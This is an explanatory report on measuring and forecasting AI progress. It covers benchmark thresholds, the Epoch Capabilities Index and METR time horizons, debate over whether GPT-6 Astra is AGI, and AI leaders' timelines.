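Small gains in reliability can greatly raise the success rate on long jobs. If a job has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, a model that is 99% reliable at each step finishes 37% of the time. At 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time. An employer could reasonably find the first model useless and the second a substitute for a member of staff, although their reliability per step differs by less than one percentage point. Models that can notice and correct their mistakes do better than this calculation suggests,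 and learning to do so would also raise the success rate sharply.

Some evidence of abrupt change also remains under metrics that give partial credit. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by pretraining loss instead of size in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. On MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark, performance began to improve only once the loss fell below a certain level. The same threshold appeared when they measured the probability given to the correct answer, which allows partial credit. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) cites other abrupt changes that remain under continuous metrics.

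*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, change abruptly at the same time. Its models are very small, however, so the result does not show that frontier models will suddenly acquire economically important skills.

### Predicting a threshold

If the metric critique is right, developers may be able to predict an ability before it becomes obvious. They can test small models on enough questions to detect very low success rates, then extrapolate to larger ones. A model that succeeds once in a thousand tries would answer about ten of ten thousand questions correctly. This method works best for short problems with exact answers. Running ten thousand trials of a task that takes days is impractical.

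Du and colleagues' results suggest another method: find the loss at which an ability begins, then use a scaling law to work out which training run will reach that loss. But nobody knows what that loss is until someone has trained a model past it. The scaling law may also be inaccurate. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on runs larger than those used to fit it and found that it predicted them poorly, with errors that grew as the gap in compute widened.

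Developers can predict the next model's loss better than its abilities, and they can predict an ability best when existing models already show some of it. Neither method helps much with forecasting AGI, because there is no agreed test for it and no one knows what loss it would correspond to.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks cannot show whether AI capability is growing smoothly over many years. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, they are useful for one to three years before they saturate. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) therefore combines 41 benchmarks on one scale.

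GPT-4 and a model from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but models released between them took both older and newer tests. Epoch AI uses these overlaps to estimate how much harder each newer test is. A model gets a higher ECI if it does well on harder tests. Each benchmark has an S-shaped curve that links a model's capability to its expected score:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − d)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *d* is the benchmark's difficulty and *k* is the steepness of the curve. Epoch AI fixes the units by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

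The curve also shows how one benchmark can make steady progress look like a leap. Suppose a test has a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.3. Models with capabilities of 135, 145, 155 and 165 would score 1%, 18%, 82% and 99%. Each step in capability is ten units, but the middle step adds 64 points and the other two add 17 each. Someone who saw only these scores would think that progress had sped up sharply and then slowed. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this as a problem of sensitivity, since a test whose questions are all about equally hard can detect differences only among models near that level.

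ECI has not risen at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether the near-doubling of ECI's pace in April 2024 was a real change. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early data and compared how well they predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. It did the same for three other measures: METR's time horizons, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks.

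Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, all but WeirdML. Two straight lines fit those three best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some steadily accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so it is unclear from the data whether progress sped up suddenly in 2024 or more gradually.

WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that developers have not focused on in training. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Its trend may look steady because the speed-up was limited to skills that developers targeted, or because there is too little early data to detect it.

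The more basic objection is that equal gains on ECI may not be equal gains in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models without showing how much better one is than another. He says one extra degree is the same amount of warming anywhere on the Celsius scale, but no one has shown that a gain from 130 to 140 on an AI index equals a gain from 150 to 160. If he is right, the claim that progress doubled in speed depends partly on how Epoch AI built ECI.

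A single scale also hides uneven skills. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that some tests are trivial for people but hard for models, which makes it difficult to place people and models on one scale. It proposes splitting ability into four dimensions instead.

### METR's time horizons

METR tries to avoid abstract units by measuring the difficulty of a task in human working time. Its staff pay skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The time for a task is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. METR then runs each model on the same tasks, normally six times each, and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time. The curve has this form:

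P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues found that models' 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as their 50% horizons, which makes *k* about 0.86. GPT-5, with a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, would therefore complete 80% of tasks that take a person about 27 minutes.

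A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not how long the model works on its own. Models usually finish several times faster than people. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

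The o3 figure below comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the conference version of the original paper. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure comes from *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an AXRP interview with a METR researcher.

| METR listing | Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| April 2025 | o3 | About 1 hour 50 minutes |
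| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 50 minutes |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The last row comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which added harder tasks because the old set had too few that the latest models couldn't complete. In May, METR had warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The new tasks make the 27-hour figure more credible but less directly comparable with the earlier rows.

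Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The table's endpoints imply a slightly slower rate, because going from one hour to 27 takes about 4.8 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Doubling used to take much longer. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

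### How far to trust the time horizons

METR lists many limitations. Its tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and vague goals. The human testers also lack background knowledge of the project, so a task that takes them two hours may take an experienced employee less time. Models did worse on messier tasks, and their success rates dropped substantially when METR judged the overall quality of their work instead of running automatic checks.

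The November update included some tasks that require judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A model with a 27-hour horizon on checkable work can therefore still fail at a much shorter task that needs good judgment.

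The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks which take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as those which take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-4's horizon was five minutes, so part of the 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 took less improvement than the same gain would have taken above 30 minutes. The doublings since GPT-5 have all been above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises faster.

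The growth rate of METR's time horizons seems more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026) redid the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and for people who tried a task and failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as two people usually differ, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way.

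Checking the longest tasks is also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of specialist work. So estimates at the top of the scale are likely to remain less certain than the rest.

The most serious challenge comes from data on real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the horizons that OpenAI and Google report for internal tasks with METR horizons extrapolated from ECI scores. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizon for the best models of September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

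Naam's extrapolation is far above anything METR has measured. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, METR's 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours, which is still 27 times OpenAI's internal figure. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations did. METR's trend is good evidence of fast, fairly steady progress on well-specified technical tasks, but weaker evidence about ordinary work, where both the level and the growth rate may be lower.

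### How steady growth can look like a jump

GPT-6 Astra came out 13 months after GPT-5. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, that is 13/3.6, or about 3.6 doublings, and tasks become 2^3.6, or about 12 times longer. With a doubling every four months, they become about 9.5 times longer. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, this gives a horizon of roughly 22 to 28 hours. (That is what the trend implies for September 2026, not a measurement of Astra.)

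Someone who went straight from GPT-5 to GPT-6, 13 months later, would see a roughly tenfold jump, while someone who used every update would see the same growth as three or four doublings. At the old pace of one doubling every seven months, the increase over those 13 months would have been less than fourfold.

The effect is stronger for someone with a particular job in mind. Suppose a task takes a person ten hours. If METR's curve is equally steep for both models, a model with a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes would succeed at the task about 22% of the time, and a model with a horizon of 27 hours would succeed about 70% of the time. A firm might reject the first model and adopt the second, and its staff would see a sudden change even though the models had improved gradually.

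### The best cases for real breaks

Reasoning training is the clearest example of a change that earlier trends did not predict. Epoch AI found both a one-off improvement and a faster trend after o1 introduced reasoning training in 2024. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* puts growth in time horizons at about tenfold a year in early 2026, compared with threefold before 2024.

Epoch AI attributes the acceleration to several changes that developers made over the same few months, rather than to any one of them. They began using more compute for each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning and had models write out their reasoning. The improvement came mostly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers used for training.

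A productive new method did not produce a jump with every later release. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that developers might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August 2025 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning and completing larger training runs. They scaled up both, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He concluded that progress in 2025 was faster than before but without any very large jumps. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November estimate of a doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed by then.

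The best argument for a jump in capability at a single GPT release is ARC Prize's assessment of Astra, which it called "a noticeable step-function change in frontier model capabilities." OpenAI's best score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness had risen by 55 points in eight weeks.

Some of the jump comes from the scoring. ARC-AGI-3 squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions, so a model that goes from using four times as many actions as a person to using twice as many gains 19 points on a level. Halving its actions again, to match the person, adds another 75. Schaeffer and colleagues warned about nonlinear metrics like this one.

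But the scoring cannot explain everything, because a model that never finishes a level would get no credit for it under any reasonable rule. ARC Prize observed that leading models tend either to work out a game's mechanics and then play about as efficiently as people, or never to work them out. Each game therefore has a real threshold, but the average score across 55 games could still rise gradually if each new model understood a few more of them.

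The jump looks smaller when rivals' results are included, as it does on other benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in late July, so the 55-point gain came in two large steps, from two companies' models. Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by only a small margin on the broader Artificial Analysis index. The evidence for a sudden change is therefore strong for exploring unfamiliar games but much weaker for capability as a whole.

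The rate of AI progress may also have jumped around October 2025, without a famous release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since that month as before. METR's broader estimate, reported in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

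The comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so this would be a second acceleration on top of theirs. METR thinks AI's help with research probably caused most of it, but outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. If METR is right, capability could grow faster than past trends through a series of ordinary updates, each a little larger than the last or released after a slightly shorter gap.

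## Is GPT-6 Astra artificial general intelligence?

GPT-6 Astra is AGI by some loose definitions, such as having a wide range of skills at a useful level. No one has shown that it meets the definition in OpenAI's charter, and it probably fails any definition that requires lasting memory. The two executives who announced AGI in September 2026 did not say what a model must do to qualify.

### What the executives said

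In *Sam Altman on OpenAI's next model and the AI backlash*, a Sources podcast episode released two days before the launch, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" and "irrelevant marketing term," according to the Australian magazine Information Age. But he also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least," and that declaring its arrival would have no significance.

Brockman was more definite at the press briefing on 3 September. Fried reported that he said of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model," and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era." Asked directly whether Astra was AGI, he answered, "For me personally, I do think we're there" (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*). He left it "up to the reader" to decide (Washington Post, cited in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

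This was his own opinion, not OpenAI's. Franzen wrote that the company considered Astra the likely start of AGI, but Horne reported that Brockman did not go as far as declaring AGI on OpenAI's behalf, and OpenAI's official launch posts did not use the term. Brockman had been vaguer in a Stratechery interview recorded before the launch. He said that "we're into the AGI era now," but that the model to cross most people's threshold might be Astra, the model before it or the one after it.

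On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived." He congratulated OpenAI on Astra and said another 400,000 graphics processors were on their way. According to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026), he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had just called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI." Crusoe built the data centre there. Nvidia sold the chips to OpenAI, in which it had invested $30 billion in February.

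Huang had made the same claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast (Fortune, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, 2026), so by his own account AGI existed about six months before Astra came out. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that he defined AGI in March as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but did not mention that standard in September.

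### Astra under each definition

OpenAI's charter defines artificial general intelligence as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. The best evidence that Astra is autonomous is its use of ordinary software. Franzen reports that it scored 72.6% on part of OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. But Astra scored only 41.4% on AutomationBench's office workflows.

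Neither score compares the model with people doing the same work, and benchmark tasks may be harder than ordinary office work. Still, a model that fails more than half of a set of office workflows is unlikely to outperform people at most paid work. None of the tests covers physical jobs.

Constantin and The Next Web instead cite OpenAI's looser definition, "generally smarter than humans." Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that nobody can measure this without specifying which humans, which tasks, and which tools. People who accept all of Astra's test results could still disagree about whether it qualifies.

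Astra is plausibly Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's grid, since it very likely matches the median skilled adult in mathematics and programming. But no one appears to have published its results across the full range of cognitive tasks, and no published results come close to showing the 99th-percentile performance that Exceptional AGI would require.

Astra falls short of AGI most clearly under the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which requires an AGI Score of 100%. Astra has no published score, but it cannot reach 100% if it scores zero for long-term memory storage, as GPT-5 did. An evaluator who accepted workarounds might give Astra some credit for the notes it keeps in Codex.

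Astra does best on ARC Prize's definition, which is about learning skills efficiently, because it needed so few actions on ARC-AGI-3. It was far less efficient in cost. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, compared with about $342 for Astra's best run. (The second figure also pays for hardware and OpenAI's margin, so the comparison is very rough.)

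Although Astra succeeded on ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC Prize declined to call it AGI. The organization had already said when it launched the benchmark that a near-perfect score would not be "proof of achieving AGI."

### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September, a week after the launch, the AGI Society published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026), which compares Astra with the tests that researchers have proposed since 1950. The paper notes that neither Huang nor Brockman defined AGI or specified a test or standard of evidence for it, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

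For some of the best-known tests, the only evidence comes from older models. These tests include Turing's imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through conversation, and the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something that its designers cannot explain from the machine's design. Astra would probably do at least as well as its predecessors, but that is an assumption.

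Other proposed tests require the machine to have a body. In Steve Wozniak's coffee test, a machine enters an unfamiliar house and makes a cup of coffee. Astra cannot attempt this without a robot, and success would depend partly on the robot. The AGI Society also includes benchmarks for robots and self-driving cars. These benchmarks matter only to those who think general intelligence includes physical skill, which most of the definitions above leave out.

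OpenAI also has a stronger internal model than Astra. Within days of Brockman's and Huang's statements, OpenAI announced that this model had solved the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Astra put the proof into a form that a computer could check, and verified it.

The AGI Society warns against crediting Astra with the discovery. General intelligence means having many abilities in one system. Anyone who combines the best results of several systems could call a company's whole product range AGI, even though no single product has all the abilities. The proof is good evidence of what OpenAI can build, but much weaker evidence about the model that Brockman was launching. Anthropic's or Google's internal models might be equally relevant to whether AGI exists anywhere.

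### The case that AGI has arrived

The most careful argument for answering yes predates Astra. In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, argued that language models already had human-level general intelligence. They would judge a machine as people judge one another, by the breadth and depth of what it can do. In their view, general intelligence does not require perfection or mastery of every field, because no person has either, and a machine can have it without thinking or learning as people do.

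Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, made a similar case a month before the launch, in Achiam and Jaffee's *OpenAI’s Joshua Achiam* (2026). He thinks society may have crossed the threshold without fully recognising it, because people got used to abilities that would have seemed unimaginable a few years earlier.

Stratechery's interviewer suggested to Brockman that a model might need to learn continuously to count as AGI. Brockman replied that as long as the system learns from its user and adapts, whether its memory sits in the weights or in a "scratchpad" of notes is a detail. He said notes had gone "unreasonably far." He added that OpenAI had painstakingly written instructions to teach its earlier models how the company likes things done, and that some of these instructions now make Astra's work worse because it finds better methods on its own.

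The consultancy Forrester also considers Astra AGI, but by a much lower standard. *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* applies criteria the firm published in August 2025: learning new skills, collaborating and building software tools. It finds that Astra is strong at building tools, barely passes on learning because "the learning dies with the run," and is weakest at collaboration.

Forrester deserves credit for writing its criteria down in advance. But its first stage of AGI only has to work "within a specific domain under close supervision," and a system that works in one domain is hardly general. A system that needs close supervision would also fail OpenAI's requirement of high autonomy.

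If these arguments are correct, AGI existed before Astra, which also weakens the claim about the next GPT. Chen and his colleagues wrote about models from 2025, and Achiam spoke before Astra's release.

### The case that it has not

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as writing that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and calling the post an attempt at "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat."

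In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published on launch day, Marcus (2026) called the model impressive and apparently a genuine advance. He was pleased that it built symbolic models of the game worlds in ARC-AGI-3, an approach he had promoted for nearly a decade. He thought the key question was how robust that ability is. He expected Astra to do best on tasks where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

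Toby Walsh, the chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He is probably right, since even GPT-6.2 Astra, the November update, got some of the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam* wrong.

Chen and his colleagues have a good answer to Walsh. People get easy questions wrong too, as they did in the same exam, so a few silly mistakes cannot rule out general intelligence. Missing a whole ability is more serious. Someone who cannot form new memories because of a brain injury is still intelligent but could not hold most jobs, so such a gap matters much more under OpenAI's definition than under the one in *Nature*.

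Some critics also distrust the scores. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers and benchmark creators warned that Astra's records depend on heavy prompt optimisation. Prompt optimisation explains little of Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran those tests itself on private games, and Astra set a record even in the standard harness.

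### Which of the ten tasks has AI completed?

In December 2024 Marcus and Miles Brundage, a researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on ten tasks for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They would count eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. On the day Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet managed any of the tasks.

The list below follows gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, a forum thread that reproduces the tasks. The verdicts are based on public evidence up to December 2026 and are not rulings on the bet.

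| Task | Closest public evidence | Completed? |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | None known for whole films | Not shown |
| Understand a new novel beyond its literal text | None known for whole novels | Not shown |
| Write biographies and obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Astra made false statements at a rate of 4.2% in an OpenAI test | Not shown |
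| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Near-perfect play on 55 unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games | Partly |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Astra formatted a contract in an OpenAI demonstration | Not shown |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free original code for a non-expert | 74.1% on DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark | Not shown |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no help | None known | No |
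| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no help | None known | No |
| Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries with little or no help | OpenAI's internal model solved the Navier–Stokes problem | Arguable, but not by Astra |
| Turn any published proof into a form a computer can check | Astra did this for the Navier–Stokes proof | Probably |

The case for completion is strongest for the last task. Marcus and Brundage wrote "arbitrary" proofs, so one success is not quite enough, but the proof of a famous open problem is about as hard a test as anyone could choose.

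The discovery task is more doubtful, because it requires a "paradigm-shifting" result. Mathematicians had posed the Navier–Stokes problem long before, and solving it may not change how they think about fluids. The bet covers any AI, so the internal model's proof could count towards it even though the proof isn't evidence of whether Astra is AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 covers only part of the video game task, because its games are small and turn-based, while most commercial video games are larger and run in real time. Still, Astra learned one of the games in an impressive way. In one extra test, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code as it played. In a maze game with guards and patrols, Astra built separate programs to find a route, handle combat and predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened.

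Even on a generous count, then, AI has completed about three of the ten tasks, and Astra about two.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus also co-wrote Hendrycks's definition of AGI, which is based on a well-educated adult. The dates do not support this accusation, since Marcus and Brundage published their tasks 10 months before that definition and 20 months before Astra.

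But Forrester is right that the tasks set a much higher standard. Roytburg offers them as concrete tests of the definition based on a well-educated adult, but hardly any well-educated adults could write an Oscar-calibre screenplay. According to the forum thread, four tasks suit ordinary adults, two need an expert, and four are at the limit of what the best people can do, so eight successes must include at least two of the last four. Passing would be strong evidence for AGI, but failing is only weak evidence against it, because a person who failed would still be generally intelligent.

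### What financial markets imply

Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, uses real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation, to judge whether investors expect AGI. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so expectations of fast growth should push these rates up. According to Roytburg, Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10% a year, real rates should be near 10%.

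Real rates are nowhere near that. They have risen by three or four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes some of the rise to spending on data centres, but Astra's launch added little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term US Treasury yields have fallen by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points around major model releases. Halperin thinks this suggests the releases disappointed investors.

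Share prices are harder to interpret. On the first trading day after Huang's post, Nvidia fell 2%, while CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends heavily on OpenAI, rose 15%. Investors may have been reacting to OpenAI's competitive position rather than to AGI.

The interest rate evidence concerns AGI as an economic force. It cannot show whether a model has the abilities of an educated adult, because companies may take years to put such a model to use, and investors may be wrong. Halperin also says that Astra's generation of models has "absolutely" not achieved AGI, but his own trial used GPT-5.6, which needed three hours of his supervision to move his playlists from iTunes to Spotify.

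### What a declaration would change

Declaring AGI would once have had large financial consequences. Under OpenAI's original arrangement with Microsoft, OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI systems. OpenAI could in principle have denied its largest investor access to those systems by declaring that it had reached AGI.

The two companies limited that power in October 2025. Under the new terms, an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, even after AGI. The panel's confirmation would still end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. If it came before 2030, it would also end Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

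By September 2026 this trigger had also been removed, so a verdict from the panel would no longer determine who gets paid. According to Horne, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger and had become more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept." Stratechery's interviewer also understood that the term was no longer in the Microsoft agreement.

This probably made it easier for Brockman to speak freely about AGI. If OpenAI's president had told reporters "we're there" a year earlier, he would have been commenting on a contract worth billions. Now he could call AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" (quoted from The New Stack in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*) and announce the AGI era in the same briefing.

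The term "AGI" still has commercial value. OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, and Walsh told Information Age that the company needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. That gives its executives a reason to suggest that AGI is here, and no one can prove them wrong because there is no agreed test for it.

A much narrower threshold had more effect on Astra's release. OpenAI's safety rules include a "critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model reaches if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI delayed the launch for more safety testing after determining that Astra might reach that level, then restricted its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers, according to Fried.

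## What dates have company leaders and prominent researchers given?

Amodei and Hassabis, who run two of OpenAI's main rivals, expect human-level AI before 2030. Altman gives no year but talks as if it has nearly arrived. The best-known sceptics mostly focus on what current models lack, and few give a date.

The forecasts below come from the speakers' own interviews, essays, posts and bets. They are for different milestones, so an earlier date doesn't always mean a more optimistic view of the technology.

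| Speaker | Occasion | Milestone | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | US Senate, May 2023 | AGI | "May take a long time" |
| Sam Altman | Podcast, December 2026 | The singularity | "On the eve," no year |
| Dario Amodei | Davos, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost everything | 2026 or 2027 |
| Dario Amodei | Davos, January 2026 | AI better than people at everything | One to two years, maybe a little longer |
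| Demis Hassabis | Paris, 2025 | AI with every human cognitive ability | 50% by the end of the decade |
| Demis Hassabis | Wall Street Journal, October 2026 | The same | Two to three years |
| Shane Legg | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, October 2023 | AI that can do the mental tasks people typically can | 50% by 2028 |
| Elon Musk | Reply to a question, May 2024 | AGI | "Next year" |
| Elon Musk | Post, December 2024 | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2025 |
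| Geoffrey Hinton | Post, May 2023 | AI that overtakes human intelligence | 5 to 20 years |
| Yann LeCun | Davos, January 2026 | Human-level AI | Never by training language models alone |
| François Chollet | Article on o3, December 2024 | AGI | When nobody can devise tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI |
| Gary Marcus | Bet, December 2024 | AI succeeds at eight of ten set tasks | Not by the end of 2027 |

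### How the dates have changed

Hassabis has moved his date the most. In May 2023 he expected "very capable, very general systems in the next few years" (Fortune, 2023), a looser milestone than AGI. At Davos in January 2026 he stood by his 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade, but he also described his timeline as five to ten years, which would mean 2031 to 2036. In a conversation at Stanford University, which McDowell (2026) published in June, he put AGI at about 2030, give or take a year. By October he was telling the Wall Street Journal that AGI was two to three years away and that he was "updating nearer and nearer" (Kanchwala, 2026).

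The size of that change depends on the starting point. The middle of his latest range is spring 2029, which is about four years earlier than the middle of "five to ten years" but less than two years earlier than the end of 2030. He told the Stanford audience that AI agents had become useful that year and that several developments were coming together sooner than he had expected.

In 2023, Legg, Hassabis's co-founder at DeepMind, gave an earlier date. Their definitions explain at least part of the gap, since Legg's AGI only has to do what people typically can, while Hassabis's has to match the greatest scientists. Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test," in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can work out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. Far less text survives from before 1911 than modern models train on, so a system might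 fail for lack of training data, which would make the result hard to interpret.

Amodei's forecast has changed little. In 2024 he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026, and in January 2025 he said 2026 or 2027, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. A year later he thought this would not be "that far off" and predicted it would take another one to two years. The early end of his range has almost passed, and no one has shown a model that outperforms almost everyone at almost everything.

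Altman's language has become bolder but no more precise. In February 2025 he wrote that systems pointing towards AGI were "coming into view." That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." According to Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, he later told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI, then called this "a spiritual statement, not a literal one" and said that AGI still needed many medium-sized breakthroughs.

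Altman has since switched to talking about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI improves faster than people can understand or control. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) reported his claim in July. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that he contradicted this on a podcast released on 6 December, saying humanity was only "on the eve of the singularity." These statements show how Altman feels about the pace of progress, but they don't give a date that anyone can check.

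### The Davos exchange

Amodei and Hassabis explained their disagreement in January 2026, in a session called *The Day After AGI*. They differed mainly on how far AI can speed up its own development, according to the World Economic Forum's transcript.

Amodei expected models that are good at coding and AI research to help build the next generation, which would help build the one after that even faster. He said some Anthropic engineers had stopped writing code and only edited what the model wrote. He thought models might be six to 12 months from doing most or all of a software engineer's work. He expected some steps to stay slow, including making chips and training the models, but found it very hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years.

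Hassabis agreed that such a loop could work in coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check an answer. In the natural sciences, someone may have to make a new compound and test it in a laboratory. His idea of AGI also includes working robots, and building and testing hardware takes time. He suspected that in some fields AI might need people to help run the loop until it was already AGI. If so, the loop could not produce AGI in those fields. He also thought one or two ingredients might still be missing.

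A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose AGI is *T* years away at the current pace, AI cannot speed up a share *f* of the remaining work, and it makes everything else *s* times faster. The time left is:

*T* × (*f* + (1 − *f*) / *s*)

With *T* set at ten years, purely for illustration, the results are:

| Share of work AI cannot speed up | Everything else 2 times faster | Everything else 10 times faster |
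|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5 years | 1.9 years |
| 50% | 7.5 years | 5.5 years |

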